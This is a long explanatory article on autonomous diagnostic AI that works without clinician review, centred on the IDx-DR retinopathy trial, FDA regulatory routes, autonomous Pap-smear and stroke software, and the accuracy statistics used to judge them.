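# Diagnostic AI authorized to work without clinician review

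## Diagnostic software that assists and diagnostic software that decides

Diagnostic software takes medical data, most often an image such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and returns information about whether a disease is present. Assistive AI marks, scores or sorts findings for a clinician, who looks at the same image or data and makes the diagnosis. Diagnostic software has worked this way for most of its history, but since 2018 regulators have also allowed a few products that use autonomous diagnostic AI, whose results are used without a clinician interpreting the underlying image or data.

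The first autonomous product was IDx-DR, which detects eye disease in people with diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in April 2018. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), whose affiliations include the manufacturer, IDx, call it the first such authorization in any field of medicine in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. In Europe, companies have since obtained certification for software that assesses some skin lesions, chest X-rays and mammograms without a clinician reading the images. Vara, a Berlin company, announced that its software was certified to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them.

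### Marking, scoring, sorting and deciding

The oldest kind of diagnostic software, usually called computer-aided detection (CADe), marks spots on an image, such as a possible nodule on a lung scan. The radiologist reads the whole scan and judges each marked spot. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) describes such software as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist".

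Scoring software (computer-aided diagnosis, CADx) goes further and assesses the spot, for example by estimating the probability that the nodule is malignant. The US rule for cancer-scoring products, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves diagnosis and patient management to the clinical user. It also requires the manufacturer to prove that readers perform better with the software than without it. An autonomous product has no reader whose performance could be compared, so it has to be accurate by itself.

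Sorting software moves a scan with a suspected emergency to the top of the radiologist's list or sends an alert. Under the definition in FDA's *Product Classification*, it may not give any other information from the image, and every scan still reaches a clinician.

Decision-making software issues the result itself. In some products the result is a referral or an all-clear. In others the software closes only the normal cases and passes the rest to clinicians, which is called autonomous rule-out. The word "triage" doesn't establish whether a clinician sees every case. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) puts software that clears normal scans under "computer-triage", while in products that sort cases, triage means only reordering them. Vara's certified product also uses the word in its name, Autonomous Triage.

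The same trained model could do any of these jobs, depending on how people use its output, and US billing rules follow that principle. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to bill for their services, and its *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software by its output and the role of that output in care. "Assistive" software supplies data without a score or a conclusion. "Augmentative" software produces a score, index or category but no independent interpretation. "Autonomous" software interprets the data without a physician taking part at the time. The AMA's panel revised the definitions in May 2026, partly because applicants for codes had trouble telling assistive from augmentative software, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. That distinction matters little for autonomy, since a clinician makes the diagnosis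 in both cases.

### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, caused by years of high blood sugar. The vessels bulge, leak and bleed, and in the most advanced stage fragile new ones grow. Fluid can also collect in the central retina, which provides sharp vision, and cause swelling called diabetic macular edema. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retinopathy affects a third of people with diabetes. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, more than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to it each year.

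Specialists grade the damage on a numerical scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). Levels 10 to 20 mean no disease or mild disease. More than mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR) means level 35 or higher, or macular edema, in at least one eye. The threshold is based on what doctors do next. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends that people with no or mild disease come back in a year, and that people with more than mild disease be evaluated and considered for treatment. IDx-DR sorts patients at this threshold, so its result corresponds to a decision that eye doctors already had a rule for.

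Yearly screening works because treatment succeeds best when it starts early, and the early stages usually cause no symptoms. Hanhart and colleagues write that systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss. They take this figure from earlier work without deriving it, so it is better evidence that most of the loss is avoidable than of the exact rate. But Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of US patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, and that 15 years of large campaigns had not raised the share. This is why a test that the clinic treating the diabetes can do on the spot is appealing.

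Yearly screening also limits the harm of a missed case. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its 2018 decision, in which the agency argues that the disease progresses slowly and that later screenings give further chances to catch it. Those chances depend on the disease getting worse, because repeating the test on an unchanged eye adds very little. In a small study in the same summary, IDx-DR gave 23 of 24 people the same result in all ten of their imaging sessions. A repeat test the next day would therefore probably miss the same case. By next year the damage may have reached a level that the software rarely misses (in the main trial it flagged every participant at level 43 or above). This protection assumes that patients return each year, which half of them have not been doing.

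### Where a clinician can stand

A clinician can order a diagnostic test, interpret it, or act on the result. A visit that uses IDx-DR shows what happens to each role.

IDx-DR is a prescription device, so a physician first decides whether the patient qualifies as an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A member of staff then takes two photographs of each eye with a specified camera. In the trial, the operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. The software checks the image quality and prompts the operator to retake inadequate images. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) describes the two possible results, which the office receives within minutes: more than mild retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or a negative result, in which case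 the patient should be tested again in a year. Patients whose images remain unusable go to an eye-care provider.

Nobody in this sequence has interpreted the photographs, but a physician is still involved. The label that the FDA accepted includes the line "Physicians should review IDx-DR results and advise patients of recommended referrals". "Without clinician review" therefore means only that no clinician interprets the image. People still order the test and act on the result.

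Removing the clinician who interprets the image matters most for patients the software clears, because the remaining physicians give them less protection. A patient with a positive result goes to a specialist, who examines the eye and can correct a false alarm. A patient with a negative result gets no such examination. The primary care doctor can still refer the patient if something else looks wrong, but usually lacks the training to look at the photograph and disagree with the software. Hanhart and colleagues point out that the retinal specialist never meets the patients who test negative, potentially 85 to 90% of everyone screened.

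The AMA's taxonomy divides autonomous software into three levels by how much of the last role, acting, it takes over. At Level I the software recommends an action and a physician accepts or rejects it. At Level II the software gives a physician a chance to stop the action, which otherwise goes ahead. At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues until a physician intervenes. A referral that a primary care doctor passes on to the patient fits Level I, the most cautious level.

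### How to measure whether the answers are right

Researchers measure the software's accuracy by comparing its answer for each patient with an independent diagnosis, called the reference standard. For IDx-DR, expert graders at a reading center made that diagnosis from better and wider images than the software had.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test and the reference standard shows that 100 of them have the disease. The counts below are invented.

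| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Each is calculated within a single column, so neither changes merely because the disease is more or less common.

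A patient holding a result wants to know something else, namely the chance that this result is right. For a positive result that is the positive predictive value (PPV), 90 of 270, or 33%. For a negative result it is the negative predictive value (NPV), 720 of 730, or 98.6%. These run along the rows, and they depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

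If 1,000 people take the same test and only 20 have the disease, it flags 18 of them along with 196 healthy people, and the PPV drops to about 8%. The NPV rises to 99.7%, mostly because the disease is rare in this group. A program that cleared everybody without examining any images would have an NPV of 98%. Judging software that closes normal cases therefore requires knowing its sensitivity as well.

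The IDx-DR trial counted 819 patients with a usable result, of whom 198 had mtmDR. The software flagged 173 of those 198 (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%), which gave a PPV of 72.7% and an NPV of 95.7%. But the investigators deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to be sure of finding enough disease. At a prevalence of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of about 48%, so roughly half the referrals would be false alarms. Hanhart and colleagues give PPVs of 12 to 51% for autonomous retinal screening at prevalences of 10 to 15%. A PPV at the bottom of that range would mean far more false positives than the trial's specificity would produce.

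A table like the one above also omits patients for whom the software returned no result. Imageability, the share of patients whose images are good enough for the software to return a result, was 96.1% in the IDx-DR trial.

### Device classes and the routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, the basic rules for all devices. Class II devices pose moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements for a specific type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III devices pose the highest risk and require premarket approval, for which the company must show with scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* ranks this as the most stringent kind of submission. Most Class II devices take an easier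 route called 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in Class III, even if it poses little danger. Through the De Novo route, a company can ask the FDA to place a novel device of low or moderate risk in Class I or II instead. If the agency agrees, later products can use that device as their predicate, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*.

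IDx-DR entered Class II through the De Novo route, and its class did not depend on whether a clinician would read the image. Software that only marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist was in Class III until February 2020, so for almost two years the FDA had the assistive software in a stricter class than the autonomous one.

In Europe a device needs the CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that the product meets EU law. Europe has no central agency that does the FDA's job. Devices fall into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III in order of rising risk. For most Class I devices the manufacturer makes the declaration alone. For the higher classes a notified body, a private organization designated by a national authority, must assess the device and issue a certificate. CE certification allows the product to be sold across the EU but does not require any hospital or screening program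 to use it. Vara itself does not expect any screening program to switch to its autonomous product right away, and notes that some guidelines do not yet permit it.

### The claim about high stakes

These products make it possible to test the common claim that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more firmly a human stays in the loop. Some people mean this as a prediction that institutions will automate trivial decisions and keep making the grave ones themselves. Others mean it as a rule that the law should impose. Vara, for example, reads the EU's AI Act as requiring a human "on the loop" for high-risk uses. A human on the loop watches the system as a whole and can step in, whereas a human in the loop takes part in each decision before it takes effect.

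"Stakes" is also ambiguous. It can mean how bad the disease is, in which case a blinding disease is high-stakes and the 2018 authorization seems to count against the claim. It can instead mean how much harm one wrong answer does before somebody corrects it, and a yearly test for a slow disease ranks much lower on that measure. Missing a cancer on a mammogram may rank high on both.

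## Choosing a decision the software can take alone

Two programs with almost the same accuracy can have very different roles. In February 2018, two months before it authorized IDx-DR, the FDA authorized ContaCT, Viz.ai's program for finding blocked large arteries in the brain scans of people with suspected stroke. The FDA summary in Innolitics' *ContaCT* gives a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%, compared with 87.4% and 89.5% for IDx-DR. Yet ContaCT may only alert a specialist, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The two programs differ mainly in what happens to a patient after a wrong answer.

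### How the FDA weighed the errors

The FDA regarded a missed case as the principal risk of IDx-DR, because photographing an eye does almost no physical harm. The main safeguard against this was repeating the test every year, since the disease progresses slowly. In the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA also noted that doctors advise people with diabetes to see an eye specialist anyway to check for other conditions, so some missed patients would be diagnosed there.

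This extra safeguard is weak. When the FDA (2018) announced the decision, it justified the product partly by noting that about half of people with diabetes don't see their eye doctor every year. Those people gain the most from a test at the family doctor's office, but they have no specialist to correct its mistakes. In the same announcement, the agency told patients to have complete eye exams at 40, at 60 and whenever they have symptoms, far less often than the annual exam assumed in the summary.

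The agency saw no significant risk from false positives, because the patient goes to a specialist for an exam that guidelines recommend every year anyway. It did mention alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop taking warnings seriously after too many false ones. But the agency's reasoning about risk covers only the patient, and each unnecessary visit also uses up a specialist's appointment.

It also helped that IDx-DR returns one of two results, each with its next step. If it gave a probability such as 40%, a primary care doctor would have to decide what number justifies a referral, a choice IDx made in advance. A positive result leads to an examination, never directly to laser treatment or an injection. The drawback is that a patient just over the threshold gets the same message as one close to losing vision, and the label calls for immediate referral in both cases.

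The benefit depends on what patients would get without the software. Take 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have mtmDR, and suppose that half of the 1,000 see an eye doctor who never misses a case. The eye doctors find 50 cases. If all 1,000 take the software test instead, it flags about 87 of the 100. The software would find more cases than the eye doctors as long as they saw fewer than 87% of the patients. But flagged patients still have to see an eye doctor. If half of the 87 go, about 44 get a diagnosis from a doctor, fewer than the 50 without the software. A review for family physicians, AAFP's *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, cautioned that nobody knew whether better detection led to earlier treatment or less vision loss.

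### What each limit protects against

A device's indication states which patients it is for and how clinics should use it. Most of the limits in IDx-DR's indication exclude patients for whom the FDA's argument would fail. The agency gave an explicit reason only for excluding pregnant women, so the purposes of the other limits must be inferred from the rest of its reasoning.

Retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy, according to the FDA. A missed case could then cause serious damage long before the next yearly test, which is normally the main safeguard against a missed diagnosis.

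People with blurred vision, lasting vision loss or floaters (specks that drift across the field of view) need an examination whatever the software finds. The cause may be something other than diabetes, and IDx-DR detects no other disease. The label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma, which people with diabetes may be more likely to develop. A false all-clear could also delay a patient who would otherwise go straight to an eye doctor.

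People with an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy need a specialist to track changes in the disease, which a yes-or-no answer can't show. The label also excludes anyone who has had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. These patients should already be in specialist care, and a negative result might persuade some of them to leave it. Laser treatment also scars the retina, so photographs of treated eyes would look different from those in the trial.

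Patients must already have a diabetes diagnosis, which limits the test to a group where retinopathy is common. Among people without diabetes, nearly every positive result would be a false alarm. The minimum age of 22 is the same as in the trial, and IDx offered no data on children.

Clinics may use only one camera, the Topcon NW400. Cameras differ in color, sharpness and field of view, and a program can be less accurate on images unlike those in its trial. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the current US label for the product, now called LumineticsCore, still names only this camera. The label also excludes people who are very sensitive to light or who take medication that makes them so, to protect them from the photography itself.

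The last limit is that the software can't use some photographs. In the trial, 10 of the 38 participants whose images were too poor for a result had mtmDR. That is 26%, about the same share as among the other participants, so clinics shouldn't treat a missing result as reassuring. The label therefore tells them to retest such patients immediately or refer them. If the software still gives no result after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient should see an eye-care provider, who can check for vision-threatening retinopathy or a cataract.

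### Earlier software that closed cases unread

Before IDx-DR, another device had closed cases that no person had read. In a Pap smear test, a technician examines cervical cells on a glass slide under a microscope, looking for cancer and the abnormal cells that precede it. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the agency approved NeoPath's AutoPap machine in September 1995 for quality control only. The machine rechecked slides that technicians had already read as negative.

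NeoPath then asked the FDA to let AutoPap screen slides before a person did. An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes the study behind the later approval, which covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and found that AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and false positives than standard practice at the time.

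The FDA approved the new use in May 1998, and Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reprints the conditions. AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully, those that looked most normal, as needing no further review. It also had to select at least 15% for a second manual reading. Laboratories could not use it on slides from high-risk patients. AutoPap was therefore ruling out disease autonomously twenty years before IDx-DR, which was the first autonomous software to also report disease.

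The 25% applied only to slides the machine could process. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a study of specimens from 2000 and 2001, 977 of 9,665 (10.1%) did not qualify for scanning, and twelve of those were abnormal. As with failed retinal photographs, a person still had to deal with all 977.

For *How Pap test automation is playing out* (2006), Titus interviewed pathologists who had used the system for years under its later name, FocalPoint. Laboratories at the health provider Kaiser Permanente in California and at Massachusetts General Hospital archived about a fifth of their slides unread. The director of the Massachusetts laboratory saw this as a way to avoid false alarms on those slides as well as save labor.

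The ban on high-risk slides caused problems. Some users asked why the women most likely to have cancer should get the less sensitive method. One laboratory learned a patient's risk status only after loading her slide and then had to remove it. Its share of slides that no one read fell from 23 or 24% to about 18%. Another ran high-risk slides through the machine and then had technicians read them all by hand.

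The second laboratory's practice answers most of the objection. A high-risk group contains more abnormal slides, so at the same sensitivity the machine would wrongly close more of them. This is a good reason to have a person read every high-risk slide, but not a reason to avoid using the machine as an additional check. Titus also reports that many European laboratories raised the unread share to as much as 50%. Her evidence comes from a few laboratories, some of them anonymous, so it doesn't establish how common such departures were.

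Scotland used autonomous rule-out for the same disease as IDx-DR, but in a screening program that already had human graders. The World Health Organization case study *Scotland, United Kingdom* dates the national introduction of the "autograder" to 2012. The number of patients was growing by 3 to 5% a year. The software identifies the roughly 40% of patients with the lowest risk, and the program invites them back in one or two years. Graders read everyone else's images.

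The software checks image quality and looks for microaneurysms and dot hemorrhages, which are tiny bulges and spots of bleeding that appear early in the disease. An earlier study of 6,722 patients had suggested that it could cut manual grading by more than 45%. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the Scottish program then requested an audit of 78,601 images to test whether the software would perform as well in other screening centers. *Costs and consequences of autograding* (2013) concluded that automated grading met Scotland's national standards and was likely to be cost-effective compared with manual grading.

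In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011) tested automated grading in a routine service that took two photographs of each eye. The software caught 98.3 to 99.3% of the cases that needed referral and all 192 cases in the two most advanced categories. It would have reduced manual grading by 26 to 38%.

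These sensitivities look much better than IDx-DR's 87.4%, but the two programs use different thresholds. The Scottish software closes only cases in which it finds no sign of disease, while IDx-DR also clears mild disease. The cautious setting is practical in Scotland because a false positive takes a grader only a few moments to check, whereas a false positive from IDx-DR sends the patient to a specialist. The right threshold therefore depends on who handles the positive results.

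### A checklist for other diagnoses

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any other diagnosis.

1. How much harm does a missed case do before anyone can correct it? The severity of the disease at its worst matters less here than the damage in the meantime.
2. When is the next chance to catch the miss? It should come on a fixed date, and patients have to turn up for it. A repeat that uses the same software on an unchanged patient hardly counts.
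3. Who sees the positives, and what does a false one cost? The best case is a quick check by someone able to overrule the software. The worst is a treatment that starts automatically.
4. How good is the reference standard? Ideally it uses better information than the software gets. If it is only one clinician's reading of the same image, a trial can show that the software agrees with that clinician, mistakes included.
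5. What do patients get today? Where many get no test, an imperfect one can help. Where an expert already reads every case, the software has to do at least as well as the expert, or save enough time or money to justify doing worse.

The first two questions matter most. Poor answers to both are hard to make up for elsewhere, because having specialists check every positive does not help a patient whom the software has wrongly cleared.

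### Suspected stroke

Suspected stroke does badly on both. When a large artery is blocked, brain tissue dies by the minute, so a screening the next year could not make up for a miss. The FDA's summary for ContaCT cites a study in which each minute saved before treatment gave patients an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life.

Letting the software act alone works much better for positive results, because a neurovascular specialist can look at a flagged scan at once and easily dismiss a false alarm. Viz.ai built its product around this. In the 44 true cases with recorded times, the alert reached the specialist an average of 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes through the ordinary route. If all 52 minutes saved carried through to treatment, they would be worth about seven months of healthy life, at 4.2 days a minute. The FDA acknowledged that the comparison might be biased,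 since only 85 of the 300 scans in the study had a recorded time for the ordinary route, but it considered the gap too large for bias to explain.

The software can provide all of this benefit without closing a case. If ContaCT misses a blockage, the radiologist still finds it in the usual way, and the FDA concluded that the patient is no worse off than before. That conclusion would no longer hold if radiologists stopped reading scans that ContaCT had not flagged.

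The reference standard is weaker than the one for IDx-DR. Neuroradiologists set it by reading the same scans that the software analyzed, and another neuroradiologist settled disagreements. A radiologist already reads these patients' scans, so an autonomous version would replace an expert.

Some providers may have begun to assume that a scan is clear when imaging software for strokes gives no alert. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to providers because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know what the software was for. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warned that a scan without an alert may still contain a blockage, that some products do not check every artery in the brain, and that relying on them for diagnosis could lead to injury or death.

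Better accuracy has not changed the software's role so far. A newer program, described in Innolitics' *Methinks CTA Stroke*, found 108 of the 110 blockages (98.2%) in a study of 336 scans, but it too may only sort scans and send alerts. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, and patients whose blockages it missed would have no later test to catch the mistake.

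## Designing a trial that can justify removing the clinician

Because no clinician would correct the software, IDx had to test the whole process, from taking the photographs to returning an answer. Between January and July 2017, the investigators enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care practices in the United States. The organizers raised $22 million to complete the study, according to Healio's *Artificial intelligence zeroes in on DR* (2018). That is about $24,000 per participant.

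### One visit, two sets of images

The participants were 22 or older and had diabetes, no diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms. Employees of the practices operated the cameras after four hours of training. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, they also had to document ten successful imaging sessions before the trial began. If professional photographers had taken the pictures, the trial would have tested the software on better images than a family doctor's office produces.

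The operator took two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. If three attempts produced no usable pictures, the operator widened the pupils with drops and could try three more times. If those attempts also failed, the software gave no result.

Later in the same visit, a professional photographer certified by the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center took a second set of images with a different camera. The center has graded retinal images for major diabetes studies. The set included four pairs of wide stereo photographs of each eye, which show depth and cover more than twice the area in the operator's pictures. It also included optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina to reveal swelling. Three readers at the center graded each set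 of photographs, and the majority decided the grade.

Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the software's answers, so those answers could not influence their work. IDx, the company that paid for the study, also had to be kept from the data because it had a large stake in the result. University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018) identifies Michael Abràmoff, who led the study, as the founder and president of IDx. Another author sat on the company's board. An outside firm therefore locked the software before the trial and held the images and results, which IDx could not see until the data were final. A contractor managed the data, although one of its employees was also an author.

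Locking the software also stops it from learning, so the first and last participants took the same test. Keane and Topol (2018), in *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, describe the belief that diagnostic AI keeps learning as a common misconception.

### Why the comparison was not with an eye doctor

Eye doctors miss a lot of early retinopathy, although they are the obvious comparison for the AI because patients would otherwise see them. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the eye through an instrument, found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the ETDRS standard identified. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a trial of a competing product, EyeArt, that used the same reading center. General ophthalmologists identified 35 of 170 diseased eyes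 (20.6%) and retina specialists 22 of 37 (59.5%). EyeArt flagged more than 96% of the diseased eyes in each group.

Using such a doctor as the reference standard would make accurate software look inaccurate. Suppose that 100 patients have the disease, that the doctor finds 33 of them, and that the software finds 87, including all of the doctor's 33. The software's other 54 correct results would count as false alarms. The investigators could instead have had the reading center judge both the software and the doctors, and tested whether the software did as well as the doctors. But software that found only half the cases would have found more than the general ophthalmologists did in the EyeArt trial.

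The EyeArt comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. They almost never raised a false alarm (their specificity was 99.6%, against 88.4% for EyeArt), and only 12 of the 196 diseased eyes with a software result had severe or proliferative disease. A doctor can overlook a small hemorrhage and still recognize an eye that is close to losing vision. The retina specialists' figure is based on 37 eyes. Some of the study's authors work for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt.

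A comparison with doctors is still useful because it shows whether patients would be better off than they are today. Veeva's *computer detection of diabetic retinopathy compared to clinical examination* lists such a study of 600 people whom doctors had referred for a dilated eye exam. To justify removing the clinician, though, IDx needed to know how many patients the software would miss, and a comparison with doctors who miss most of them can't establish that. Healio quotes the aim as "the highest standard for what everyone will agree upon". Developers of later systems, including AEYE Health, made the same choice. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes AEYE Health's trials.

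The reading center also had better images than the software, which made the test much harder. In an earlier laboratory study, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%, ten points higher than in the trial. Experts in that study set the reference standard from the same pictures that the software analyzed, so a hemorrhage outside the frame did not count as a miss. In the EyeArt trial, the software wrongly cleared seven diseased eyes, and in each of them only one of the four wide photographs showed any retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues also attribute IDx-DR's lower sensitivity in the trial to the higher quality of the reference photographs and to the trial taking patients as they came, whereas laboratory collections tend to be selective.

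Even this standard misses some disease. The OCT scans showed swelling at the center of the retina in 19 participants, but the readers identified only 6 of them from the photographs. The main analysis used the photographs alone, and also counting the OCT cases lowers the sensitivity to 85.9%.

### Recruiting enough people with the disease

The investigators calculated that they needed 149 participants with mtmDR and 682 without. To find enough participants with mtmDR, they could recruit extra people with poorly controlled diabetes under the protocol, which is known as enrichment. Partway through the trial, the practices began to look for patients with high fasting blood sugar or an HbA1c (a blood measure of average sugar levels over the past few months) above 9%. A statistician who knew neither the software's results nor the reading center's grades decided when enrichment would start.

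| Recruitment | mtmDR | No or mild disease | Total | Share with mtmDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 403 | 500 | 19.4% |
| Enriched | 101 | 218 | 319 | 31.7% |
| All analyzed | 198 | 621 | 819 | 24.2% |

At the ordinary rate of 19.4%, the investigators would have needed about 1,020 people to find 198 cases. Abràmoff and colleagues give the overall share of cases as 23.8%, which doesn't match their own counts. They describe the sample as representative of Americans with diabetes, which is true for age, sex and race but not for blood sugar, so 19.4% is a better guide to what a clinic would see.

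Enrichment can also change the accuracy figures, an effect called spectrum bias. People with badly controlled diabetes tend to have more advanced retinopathy, which is easier to detect, so enrolling more of them can inflate sensitivity. It can lower specificity too, because those among them without mtmDR are more likely to have mild damage that software may mistake for something worse.

The investigators had planned to correct specificity for enrichment. Using a regression model, they estimated that it would have been 90.7% without enrichment, compared with the 89.5% they observed. This implies a specificity of about 91% among the ordinary recruits and 87% among the enriched ones, a difference in the direction expected from spectrum bias.

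The reported sensitivity of 87.2% was not corrected for enrichment, although the FDA summary and the trial's registry entry, as reproduced on the website Syfrah, describe it as corrected. Abràmoff and colleagues write that they planned no such correction for sensitivity, and their model had no enrichment term. It had only a standard adjustment for small samples, which here amounts to adding half a case each to the detected and missed cases. That gives 173.5 of 199, or 87.2%, and accounts for the entire difference from the observed 87.4%. So nobody has published a sensitivity for ordinary recruits alone. The investigators found no significant effect of HbA1c on sensitivity, though with 198 cases they could have missed a moderate one.

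### Who dropped out of the count

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed the procedures and 819 were in the main analysis. Of the 73 who completed the procedures but were not in that analysis, 40 had no completed grade from the reading center and 33 got no result from the software. The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 people who had a grade, an imageability of 96.1%.

The FDA summary gives these same numbers in one place and different ones elsewhere, though the differences don't change the verdict on the trial. In the other version, 857 people had a grade, 35 had no grade, and 38 got no software result. The last two groups total 73 people in both versions, so the versions seem to classify five people differently. With 857 as the denominator, imageability is 95.6%. Among people without a software result, the share with mtmDR is 26% in the summary and 30% (10 of 33) in the paper.

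Of the people who dropped out, 47.9% had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10.4% of those in the analysis. The accuracy figures are therefore least informative about patients whose eyes are hard to photograph. The people who dropped out were also older, and 46.6% of them were Black, compared with 28.2% of those in the analysis. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001.

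Trial designers have to choose how to count patients who get no result. In the EyeArt trial, Lim and colleagues counted unusable images as positive, because a clinic would refer those patients. If the IDx trial had counted its 33 patients without a result the same way, sensitivity would have been 88.0% (183 of 208) and specificity 86.3% (556 of 644). If clinics sent such patients home without a referral, the effective sensitivity would be 83.2%, so following the label's instruction to retest or refer them adds almost five points.

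### Did the software beat its thresholds?

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the software exceeded all its superiority endpoints, which they give as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both estimates were above these thresholds, but Keane and Topol pointed out that the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes 85%. The software would miss about 18 of every 100 patients with the disease at the lower end of that interval and about 9 at the upper end.

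According to the paper's methods section, the IDx-DR trial had to rule out the null hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75% or specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures, 85% and 82.5%, were the alternative hypotheses, the performance the investigators assumed when calculating how many people to enroll. The planned sample is consistent with this, since 149 diseased participants give about an 85% chance of ruling out 75% if the true sensitivity is 85%. However, the paper also links the higher figures to regulatory requirements, and the FDA summary calls them performance thresholds. The most likely interpretation is that the standard had two parts, which for sensitivity meant an estimate above 85% and a lower confidence limit above 75%. IDx-DR met both parts.

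The trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. If it were exactly 85%, the software would still flag 173 or more of the 198 about one time in five. It would have had to flag about 179 to rule out 85%. If the true sensitivity is 87%, a trial with the same statistical power would need about 2,700 participants with mtmDR, or more than 11,000 people in total at this trial's prevalence, which would have been very hard to pay for. This problem does not affect specificity, because its lower limit was 86.5% even without the correction, well above 82.5%.

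The 40 people without a grade add more doubt. The investigators ran a worst-case analysis in which they assumed that the software was wrong about every one of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%. They note that this still rules out 75%. Keane and Topol add that it no longer meets the 85% endpoint. (The FDA summary describes the analysis differently, as assuming that all the ungraded people had mtmDR. But then specificity would not have changed, and the reported specificity did.)

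In the worst case, a sensitivity of 75% is less securely ruled out than the published interval, 76.7% to 84.2%, suggests. The worst-case estimate of 80.7% matches the result of the investigators' model for 173 of 214, so they apparently counted 16 of the ungraded people as missed cases. The usual method reproduces their interval for the main result exactly, but for 173 of 214 it gives about 75% to 85%.

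The worst case is far-fetched. If the ungraded people were like the rest, about ten of them had mtmDR and the software missed one or two. But the estimate would fall below 85% if the software missed as few as six cases in this group and detected none.

Which cases the software missed matters as much as how many. It flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above and 28 of the 29 people whose photographs showed significant macular edema. So at least 24 of the 25 missed patients had retinopathy at level 35, the lowest level that counts as mtmDR, and no significant edema on the photographs. Waiting another year is least dangerous for these patients, which is a better argument for the product than the 85%. The evidence on proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, is limited. The software flagged all 16 participants who had it, but with so few of them the true miss rate could be as high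 as 20%. Keane and Topol conclude that the trial was too small to establish how well the software detects disease that needs urgent treatment.

### What a result means in an ordinary clinic

The trial's PPV of 72.7% and NPV of 95.7% apply only to a group in which about 24% of people have mtmDR. If 100 of 1,000 patients had it, the observed sensitivity and specificity would give 87 correct referrals and 94 false alarms, which is the PPV of about 48% mentioned earlier. The NPV would be 806 of about 818, or 98.5%.

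The next table repeats the calculation for other groups of 1,000.

| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 66 | 97 | 9 | 40% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 87 | 94 | 13 | 48% | 98.5% |
| 19.4% (ordinary recruits) | 170 | 84 | 24 | 67% | 96.7% |
| 24.2% (whole trial) | 211 | 79 | 31 | 73% | 95.7% |

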